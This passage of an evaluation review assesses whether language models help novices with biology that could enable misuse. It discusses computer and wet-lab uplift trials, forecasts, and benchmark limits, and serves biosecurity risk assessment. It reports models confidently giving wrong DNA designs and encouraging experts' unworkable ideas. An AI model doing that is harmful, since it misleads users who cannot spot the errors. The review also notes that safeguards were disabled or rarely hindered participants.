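### What grading can measure

Despite these problems, graded plans test abilities that fixed questions don't. The writer has to anticipate what could go wrong and notice when two sensible choices don't fit together. One team in the RAND trial earned one of the highest scores by simplifying the biological part of its plan and putting its effort into the rest. An exam on either part alone would not have shown the value of that decision.

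Comparing two groups also removes some of the graders' errors. If graders score every plan one point too high, both groups' averages are too high, but the difference between them is still correct. This is a strong argument for trials with a control group.

The argument assumes that graders make the same errors about both groups, which may not be true when one group uses a model. Language models write fluently and include a lot of detail. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, and suspected that some of the gain in completeness came from writing down more of what they found, not from finding more. A person using a search engine may read an important detail and not write it down. Graders who don't know which plans involved a model can still prefer the longer ones.

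The Amazon trial reduced this problem by giving everyone the same form and an example of a finished plan. Its graders also had instructions not to penalise brief notes if the writer could clearly have supplied more detail. Even so, a mistake stated confidently and in detail may be harder to notice than missing information. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some model-written protocols in a wet lab and found them feasible, but none of these trials checked whether higher-graded plans would have worked more often. Trials with answer keys or physical results do not rely on a specialist's impression of a plan.

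## Trials with novices at the computer and in the laboratory

The fourth premise of the argument requires that an untrained person could get good advice from a model and then carry it out. High test scores and well-graded plans do not show either step, but two trials from February 2026 each tested one of them. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a model's knowledge novices could draw out by having them answer hard biology questions at a computer. Hong and colleagues had novices work in Active Site's laboratory and measured what they produced. The models helped a great deal at the computer but had no clear effect on the main task in the laboratory. Both trials offered largely the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference.

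### Answering questions at the computer

Ten of the 57 participants in the computer trial had mostly studied subjects such as English, film or sociology. Over two months, they worked through questions from six written tests. They could use models for some questions and had only the internet for others, alternating between the two, so differences in ability between people should largely cancel out. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Each usually did one long computer task, either with models or without.

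People with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks, but the size of the effect varied a great deal:

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of the programming tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models. They also describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but they label the interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success instead of the percentages. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 17% means odds of about 1 to 5, so the odds rose roughly fourfold, while accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

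This ratio is probably large partly because the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out questions that a web search can answer, so novices with only the internet were almost bound to do badly. The ratio would probably be smaller for everyday laboratory problems, many of which people can solve with a manual or a video. Pay may also have widened the gap. The people who took the written tests mostly earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, and they could stop once they felt they were making no progress, so they had little reason to continue a long, fruitless search.

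The novices with models also beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests that had one. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for the virologists. The comparison is uneven because the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts only 15 to 30. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine techniques, the experts scored higher, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

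### When the models did better alone

The novices often did worse than they would have by copying a model's answers. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 60.5% and the novices with models scored 42.2%. The novices therefore got only part of the available help, even though they could question several models until time ran out.

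One reason may be that novices trusted the models too little. Most participants with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. That makes sense on an exam that the model can answer more accurately than its user, but it doesn't mean a novice in a laboratory should trust every instruction.

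The novices were also overconfident. When they reported being 100% confident, those with models scored about 45% on average, and those without scored about 35%. A person planning real work would therefore often act on a wrong answer they felt sure of.

One apparent exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it and the best model alone scored 21.1%, but this is weak evidence that people and models do better together than a model alone. The novices worked on only 18 of its questions, so 27.8% probably means five right answers. A few participants also found some of the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers early.

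In the long virology exercise, participants with and without models all received the scientific paper it was based on, and the models gave no measurable advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, much of the models' value in the other tasks may have come from finding the right information. But only about 15 people did the exercise, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

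Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered the novices, because 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty with the safeguards. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes people who did not mention a problem. The researchers sorted the written comments with automated methods, including language models, and these methods also recorded a model's refusal for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who had no model.

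Models do not help non-experts this much with every kind of computer task. In the Amazon planning trial, Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks, not for biological ones. A person writing a plan must also work out what to ask. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 80% of participants with models asked the models directly for answers to the key questions. The participants' success shows that novices can get a useful answer once a specialist has written the question, which is only part of what the fourth premise requires.

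Zhang and colleagues argue in their discussion that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their results support the claim about expertise better than the claim about tacit knowledge, because nobody in the trial handled any biological material. They say it is an urgent open question whether the results carry over to the wet lab.

### How the laboratory trial worked

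Active Site recruited 153 adults around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Each could work in the laboratory for up to 156 hours, in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to catch dangerous requests. People in the internet group could read online forums but not post in them, and the study's firewalls blocked their access to language models. Participants in both groups could not email or message friends for help, and they were not allowed to study the tasks at home.

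The trial had five tasks. Pipetting, or measuring out small volumes of liquid accurately, was a warm-up. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. In the last task, participants measured the amount of a harmless piece of RNA in a sample. For each task, they received a goal but no protocol, and had to work out what they needed from the inventory. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

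Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, which was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Participants knew which group they were in, but the assessors didn't know whose work they were measuring, because two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those from both groups. Otherwise, an assessor who expected models to help might have been more generous to the people who used them.

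The researchers lowered the success threshold for virus production after the work had finished, to match what their own staff could achieve with the small amounts of material supplied. They did not yet know which participants had used models, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the trial, each had a representative on the board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design.

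### What the novices achieved

The success rates appear in the paper and in Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* *P* is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 0.33 |
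| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.76 |

The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture. People with models succeeded more often and about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference (*P* = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues did not correct for having tested several tasks, because they considered each one a distinct skill. A standard correction for four tasks would have required a *P* below about 0.0125.

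People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. At every step except the last one of DNA assembly, more people in the model group than in the other group had completed it. But the steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. If a few more people in the model group started a task, that alone could put the group ahead at several steps in a row.

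A separate analysis looked at how far each person got. For each task, it estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that models helped people progress. But the results also depend on the choice of intermediate steps. The two groups were almost level on the virus-production milestone that the researchers had registered in advance, at 13.0% with models and 13.2% without. The model group was ahead only when the researchers used a lower cut-off for that step.

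Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise overall estimate. They had not planned this analysis before the trial. They reasoned that if language models helped with cell culture, where many people succeeded, they may also have helped with tasks where few did. The analysis also accounts for differences in skill between participants.

People with language models were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as people without them, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

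The raw results for the core sequence gave a ratio of only 0.79, so the positive estimate comes from the other evidence in the trial. Using that evidence is reasonable when so few people completed the sequence, but it requires assuming that models help with different tasks to a similar degree. The results for DNA assembly give some reason to doubt this.

### Why the main result is weak evidence

Active Site had expected many more people to succeed than did. Based on pilot simulations, it assumed that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the model group (about 31) would complete the core tasks. A trial of this size would have had a 90% chance, called its power, of detecting a difference that large.

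The planners expected 53% of the internet group to succeed at cell culture, which was nearly right. But they also expected 58.5% of that group to assemble the DNA, and only 18% did. They were also wrong about where models would help, expecting them to add 27 percentage points in DNA assembly and 5 in cell culture. The observed differences were about −3 and +14.

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a success rate of about 12% with models, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Its chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would mean a success rate of about 17% with models, was still only 73%.

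Different outcomes for a few people could therefore have changed the main result. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus, and five of them had also assembled the DNA. In the model group, 14 people produced the virus, but only four of them had also assembled the DNA. If two more of those 14 had assembled the DNA, the model group would have led by six to five.

The confidence interval for the main result is correspondingly wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. In absolute terms, the interval runs from about 10 fewer successes per hundred people to 7 more. An increase of seven per hundred would roughly double the number of novices who could do the work. That could matter a great deal for a threat model in which many people try and hardly any succeed.

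The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. If the models had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.16, as they did for questions at the computer, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have succeeded, but only four did. The lower end of the computer trial's interval, 2.63, would imply about 12 successes, which still looks high, though the laboratory results do not clearly exclude it. The benefit was therefore probably smaller in the laboratory than at the computer, but it is hard to tell by how much.

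The trial also estimated what novices can do without a model, a question on which experts had disagreed. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors argues that this baseline will make future results easier to interpret. This is right, but the baseline is uncertain, because five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 15%.

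### How far the result applies

Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a novice acting alone. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified some tasks, particularly DNA assembly. Participants also didn't have to link the tasks together, so someone who failed to assemble the DNA could still try to produce the virus using materials the organisers supplied.

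Other features of the trial made the task harder than it would be for a determined person, who could work for longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask people for advice. METR's post adds that novices may need time to learn how to use models well, so a trial could underestimate what they would eventually achieve. These limits affected both groups, so they may matter less for the comparison between groups than for the success rates. But if novices mainly needed more practice with the models, a longer trial might have favoured the group with access to them.

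The results apply most directly to beginners. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from using language models in cell culture, but this was a weak test because 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience. The trial can't show whether language models would benefit a trained biologist moving into an unfamiliar field, which is a separate threat model.

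### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its results. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions for completing all three core tasks:

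| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated both the novices and the models. The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the actual success rates, the virologists' were furthest away, and the biosecurity experts' fell in between. The virologists may have been furthest off because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner.

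The ranking changes if we compare how much each group expected the models to help. The superforecasters predicted that models would double the success rate. The virologists predicted an increase of about a third, which is close to the combined analysis's estimate of 1.32. The virologists may therefore have misjudged beginners more than they misjudged models. But there were only 17 virologists, so the accuracy of their prediction could also be luck, and Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between the groups are noisy.

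The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

They were also cautious about the opposite result. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, they raised their median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to only about double the risk. This fits the idea that other obstacles, the subject of the argument's fifth premise, would remain.

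The forecasters expected results to change only gradually if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. Their median prediction for the model group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions just after learning they had been too optimistic about the models, and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues point out that scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

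### Smaller laboratory trials

There is little other evidence from people doing laboratory work. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have also run hands-on studies, but Hong and colleagues describe such studies as rare and either very small or short. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence for uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed.

The best documented of the small studies took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The participants had about three days to introduce a gene into harmless bacteria and get them to make a protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

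On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. This result could easily occur by chance. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the model group about 26% of the time.

One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt. The totals should therefore be four with the model and two without it, but Romero-Severson and colleagues report three without it. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by helping them write a better prompt, so the final success rates reflect help from a person as well as from the model or the internet.

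The researchers had first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use sound and video, expecting beginners to find it easier to follow. They observed that participants found it distracting and mostly relied on the text. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but participants complained that its long, detailed answers slowed the work down.

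Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such trials should not aim mainly for statistical significance, because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They recommend dividing the work into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. Researchers could then record where people fail and how they use the model. This approach is sensible for a trial of ten people, and Active Site's experience shows that even 153 may be too few for a clear answer. But a detailed trial would still need a control group to measure uplift.

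## Why high scores did not become laboratory success

The models in the Active Site trial did better than most virologists on written troubleshooting questions, yet few of the novices who used them assembled the DNA or produced the virus. Laboratory work may depend on skill that text cannot convey. The models may have given bad advice, or the novices may have been poor at getting good advice from them. Or the models may have helped, but the trial was too short and small to show it. Each explanation implies that the novices would fail at different points, and the trial's records show in some detail where they failed.

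### Tacit knowledge

Some laboratory knowledge is easy to write down, such as the temperature at which to keep cells. Some is hard to describe but easy to show in a video, such as how a healthy culture looks under the microscope, and some comes only with practice, such as a steady hand with a pipette. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, divides knowledge in a related way. It calls expert judgement "weak" tacit knowledge if people could write it down but rarely do. The division also includes somatic knowledge, which is muscle memory and other bodily skill, and communal knowledge, which belongs to a group of people who work together.

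A model may well have absorbed expert judgement scattered across papers and online forums, but it can't practise for its user and is at best a partial substitute for a group of colleagues. These limits are the core of the sceptics' case. Jia and colleagues take the phrase "tricks of the trade" from *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who also argues that a novice cannot recognise a model's bad advice. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology, told the Hindustan Times that making a deadly virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. If the sceptics are right, scores on written tests could keep rising for years without novices doing any better in the laboratory.

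SecureBio's scientists reply that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate, from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, that a person learns manual techniques such as pipetting within days under supervision, or weeks without it. Running a whole procedure in order and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Adjusting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM genetic engineering competition each year.

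Most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, so the figures show that basic skills are common but not that a person can easily learn them alone. The trial is better evidence on this point because its participants had no teacher. Many of them failed the pipetting test at first, so on the second day Hong and colleagues began letting people with less accurate results move on to other tasks. About 80% had passed the original test by the end of the eight weeks. They could try as often as they liked, but the result still agrees with SecureBio's estimate that the skill takes weeks to learn unsupervised.

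Cell culture is harder for the sceptics to explain. Biologists traditionally learn it from a mentor because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge the condition of the cells. Yet novices did better at it than at any other core task, and more than half succeeded even without a model. Hong and colleagues write that this success rate was much higher than anticipated, although they had planned for a similar one. The result mainly challenges the common belief that people can't learn such skills without a mentor.

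The model group did better in cell culture, which relies heavily on manual skill, and slightly worse in DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right pieces. If manual skill had been the main obstacle, the opposite would be expected, because the models should have helped most with decisions on paper and least with work done by hand. Both differences could be due to chance, so they weaken this explanation without ruling it out.

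Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with models rated it above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach sterile technique and what healthy cells look like better than text does. This supports the idea that text has limits, but also shows that some knowledge thought to be tacit is freely available on video. Because both groups could watch the same videos, a model could add little to what people learned from them. Uplift therefore depends partly on what people can already find online, which a model's test score does not measure.

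The virus production results fit the sceptics' view better. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting this task, and the organisers supplied the necessary DNA. Even so, of those who qualified, only 14 of the 53 with models and nine of the 42 in the internet group produced enough virus. Some who failed may have run out of time or chosen the wrong reagent, but others may have lacked judgement that takes longer to acquire. Because the virus was harmless and the laboratory was fully equipped, the trial provides little evidence about the top of SecureBio's scale or about communal knowledge.

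*ABC-Bench* (2026) removed most of the need for hand skill by having a model write the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA in three separate experiments. Sequencing confirmed that all three worked. The model had competent human help, because the researchers returned error messages to it until its instructions ran. The success rate was also higher than in the same project's simulated tests, probably because the model did not always check its work thoroughly when left alone. In this case, the computer test underestimated what the model could achieve in a laboratory with a person's help. Three successful runs of one procedure can't show how a model would do with harder work, but they do show that its instructions can be good enough when a robot carries them out reliably.

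### Wrong advice

The first step in DNA assembly required no laboratory skill. Participants received the sequences of 17 pieces of DNA and had to work out which ones would form the two target products and how to join them. In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials for this task, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 people succeeded, so the laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle.

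Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, checked this by reconstructing each participant's timeline and reading the conversations with the models. They also compared the requests for materials with the laboratory notebooks. Many people whom the original analysis had counted as correct had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. The team therefore recounted, using the pieces and method in each person's last attempt:

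| Stage of DNA assembly | People with models |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On this count, up to 41% of the people who could have succeeded at the bench did so (12 of 29), compared with 21% on the original count (12 of 56). Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 ended with an unworkable design, and 17 failed with a workable design. More people therefore failed because of design mistakes than bench mistakes.

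These mistakes also affected the trial's main result. Ten people with models produced the virus but did not complete the full workflow because they had not assembled the DNA. If 41% of those ten had succeeded with a correct design, about eight people with models would have completed it, compared with five in the internet group. This is only a rough estimate, because some of the ten may already have had a workable design.

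The recount could overstate the problem. It would count someone as having a bad design even if they began with the right pieces, failed because of a mistake at the bench, and then switched to the wrong ones. The 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful than the rest. If so, the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with a perfect design. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether people with the wrong pieces would have made some other error later.

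A wrong design does not prove that a model suggested it, but other evidence suggests that models did. The transcripts contain frequent incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues report that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Incorrect advice is a better explanation for why the models did not help than for why people failed, because the internet group found the task just as hard without any advice from a model.

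The choice of task also favours the wrong-advice explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues picked this decision partly because they expected models to get it right if they had enough information, and because the notebooks made the outcome easy to check. The same method might find fewer model mistakes in cell culture, where the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions.

Models from 2026 do better on the same problems. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the newer models no longer make several consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and recommend the correct pieces and method. They also handle poorly written questions much better. Torres had also noticed that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. The SecureBio and RAND team concludes that future trials could find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but no laboratory trial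 has shown it yet.

Research on other weaknesses of language models supports the view that findings from 2025 may not last. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited claims on 20 models and found that 44% had largely stopped being true by September 2026. Most of those claims described failures of capability, such as inventing references. However, models still invented facts in specialised fields, though less often, and a wrong DNA sequence seems closer to that problem than to a fake reference.

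Models from 2026 still make serious errors in harder biological work. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped biologists with doctorates work faster and write better protocols for complex virology, but that every protocol contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. When an expert suggested an unworkable idea, the model often encouraged and developed it instead of pointing out the problem. A model that gives better advice on assembling DNA may therefore still give unreliable advice on a longer project.

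### Whether the benchmarks missed the errors

The transcript analysis is partly good news for people who rely on computer tests, because if the models failed at a decision they could have made entirely on a computer, a suitable benchmark could have found the weakness without a laboratory. If the tacit-knowledge explanation were correct instead, written tests would have much less room to improve.

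But nobody had foreseen this from the existing scores. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their results on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of questions about DNA cloning, the laboratory term for this kind of assembly. They still expected models to help more with DNA assembly than with cell culture. A high score on the virology test could not have justified that expectation, because SecureBio deliberately left general molecular biology out of the test.

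The cloning questions in LAB-Bench came closer. Its successor, *LABBench2* (2026), describes them as very difficult questions about situations from real projects. It replaces them with tasks that require the model to design the whole procedure, including the choice of DNA and every step. The change suggests that the older questions did not fully test the ability to produce a complete design, which the novices needed. A model can do well on separate questions about a cloning project and still produce a design that joins the wrong pieces.

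Even a test of complete designs may not reflect what happens when a beginner uses a model. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) gives the model a fixed request from a scientist and checks the resulting plan partly with a simulator. The paper acknowledges that scientists would normally work with a model over several exchanges, and that the test does not measure whether the model's help improves experiments. The simulator also stops at the first error that would block the experiment, so it can't show whether the later steps would have worked. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise couldn't tell whether the later steps would have worked for people who used the wrong pieces.

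Benchmarks can also be less ambiguous than ordinary lab work. In *LABBench2*, experts add an error that is certain to make a protocol fail, and the model is told to name one important error because models otherwise tend to suggest several possible changes. A single answer is easier to mark, but a novice who asks why an experiment failed may well get several suggestions and have to choose among them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test that uses raw data from 100 routine tasks, because benchmarks that use charts and images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily work.

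Benchmark scores and the usefulness of models' advice have both risen since 2025, but this is weak evidence that the scores predict useful advice, because almost any two measures of model performance rose over that period. Stronger evidence would be a finding that, among models released at about the same time, those with higher scores gave novices better advice.

### The gap between a model and the person using it

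A model can give excellent answers to a specialist but poor ones to a novice who leaves out important facts. If this happened in the trial, the models' scores were correct, but the novices got only part of the benefit.

Novices with access to models used them often, sending an average of 23 messages a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. But 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture could show a model details that a beginner would not think to mention. They probably knew they could upload images, because the introductory course had covered the models' ability to read them.

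Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much people used the models and their success in cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to test this. If poor use was the main obstacle, people who used the models more should have done better. Heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). For images, the figure was 0.95 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.52).

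This is weak evidence that use made no difference. The first interval includes more than a doubling of the odds, and how much people used the model is a poor measure of how well they used it. People who are stuck are likely to ask more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking. Images also can't explain the failures in DNA assembly, where the model needed the sequences and a clear statement of the goal.

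Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without models increasingly believed a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to limitations of the models. Another possible explanation is that people expect more from a tool they have not tried.

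A medical trial shows that the same kind of gap can appear when no manual skill is involved. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes an experiment on nearly 1,300 people, led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks. Participants read a detailed scenario written by doctors, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some consulted a language model, while a control group used other sources, such as a web search or their own judgement.

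On their own, the models identified the conditions far more often than the people who consulted them did, and those people made no better decisions than the control group. Users often did not know what information the model needed. Small changes in wording could lead to very different answers, and many replies mixed good and bad advice that users could not tell apart. Participants in this trial did no manual work, so a lack of manual skill cannot be the only reason that high scores fail to help people.

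In the computer trial by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, novices with models did far better than novices without them, although they often did worse than the models alone. The trial's questions already contained the relevant facts in a specialist's words. The Oxford participants also had a written scenario, but its details were not arranged as an exam question, and they had to decide which ones to pass on to the model. A novice in a laboratory has to notice the details before passing them on.

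The same failure can be attributed to the user or to the model. Suppose a model gives correct advice 80% of the time when the question is clear and 40% when it is vague. If novices ask clear questions half the time, they will get correct advice 60% of the time. Teaching them to ask only clear questions would raise this to 80%, but so would a model that handled vague questions as well as clear ones. The finding that 2026 models handle poor questions better is therefore relevant to both explanations.

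The task matters too. OpenAI reported in *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) that GPT-5 had improved the efficiency of a cloning procedure 79-fold. Participants in the Active Site trial had access to the same model from day 28 of 39, but few of them assembled the DNA. Improving a procedure that already works is a different problem from helping a beginner choose the right pieces, so a model's best result reveals little about what an inexperienced user will get from it.

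### The limits of the trial

The design of the trial could explain the result even if the benchmarks are sound. So few people completed the full workflow that chance alone could have hidden a moderate benefit. The short duration may also have mattered, because people who spent the first weeks learning to use the equipment had less time to benefit from good advice, and those who lost time on a wrong design had fewer chances to correct it.

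Motivation is harder to judge, but low motivation alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the trials. Participants in the laboratory trial received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study protocol. That is a weaker incentive than a determined person would have, but they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Most people who took the written tests in the computer trial had even less incentive to succeed, yet the models helped them a great deal.

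The design may also have made the models look less useful than they would be in practice. In the post for METR, Luca Righetti, another senior author, points out that such a trial measures a model's abilities combined with people's skill at using it. He adds that other developers may take months to build tools that make a new model easier to use, in which case an eight-week trial would understate how much the model could eventually help novices. Righetti still thinks the trial showed that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone.

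### What would separate the explanations

In DNA assembly, bad advice and a lack of hand skill seem to have mattered about equally. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 48% ended with a workable design, and 41% of those succeeded at the bench, so 20% succeeded overall. Fixing either problem would have roughly doubled that rate. It would have risen to 41% if everyone had started with a workable design and the bench success rate had stayed the same, or to 48% if everyone with a workable design had carried it out perfectly.

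Poor use of the models could account for some of the bad designs, because a model can't choose the right pieces if the user has not given it the sequences. To separate these causes, researchers would need to change one thing at a time. The table shows how the success rate of novices with models should change if only one of the three obstacles mattered:

| Change to the trial | If hand skill was the obstacle | If the models' errors were | If poor questions were |
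|---|---|---|---|
| Give novices a correct written design | Little change | Large gain | Large gain |
| Have a specialist question the same models for them | Little change | Little change | Large gain |
| Give them more accurate models | Little change | Large gain | Gain only if the models handle poor questions |
| Let them practise at the bench first | Large gain | Little change | Little change |

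Researchers could test part of this without a laboratory by having novices and specialists put the same design problem to the same model. If specialists got the right design much more often, the novices' questions were the problem, whereas the same wrong answer for both groups would mean the model was at fault. Researchers could also learn something by asking newer models the novices' original questions, but only to a limited extent, because a better first answer would have changed what the novices asked next.

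Torres told the Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether models most help experienced biologists or people who are very good at using AI. A trial that included both groups would help to answer this. Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026. If novices with newer models do much better than the internet group, more accurate advice will be a likely reason, but people will also have had another year to learn how to use chatbots.

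## What high and low scores justify

Developers release new models every few months, so they can't wait for a laboratory trial each time they choose safeguards. They mostly rely on exams, troubleshooting questions and graded plans. A low score on these tests can be good evidence that a model adds little risk, even though a high score is poor evidence that it is dangerous.

### Why low scores are more informative

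Rule-out means using a result to conclude that a capability is absent, and rule-in means using it to conclude that the capability is present. A written driving exam is useful mainly for rule-out, because someone who doesn't know the road signs isn't ready to drive alone, but someone who knows them all may never have driven. A biology test works the same way if it covers knowledge that a good adviser needs. A model that can't explain why cells die in culture is unlikely to rescue a novice's experiment, though a correct explanation may not be enough to help.

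Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a researcher thinks, before any testing, that a new model has a 10% chance of giving novices real uplift. A model that gives real uplift would get a high score 95% of the time. A model that doesn't would still get one 50% of the time, because it may know plenty of biology without being much use to a beginner. Among 1,000 such models, the researcher should expect these results:

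| | Real uplift | No real uplift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 95 | 450 | 545 |
| Low score | 5 | 450 | 455 |

Of the 545 models with a high score, 95 give real uplift, so a high score raises the researcher's estimate from 10% to about 17%. Of the 455 with a low score, only five do, so a low score cuts the estimate from 10% to about 1%.

The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to state in odds:

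odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this score with uplift ÷ chance of this score without it).

The ratio in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 0.50, or 1.9, for a high score and 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 0.1, for a low score. To make a high score more convincing evidence of uplift, test designers would have to make high scores much rarer among models that give no uplift.

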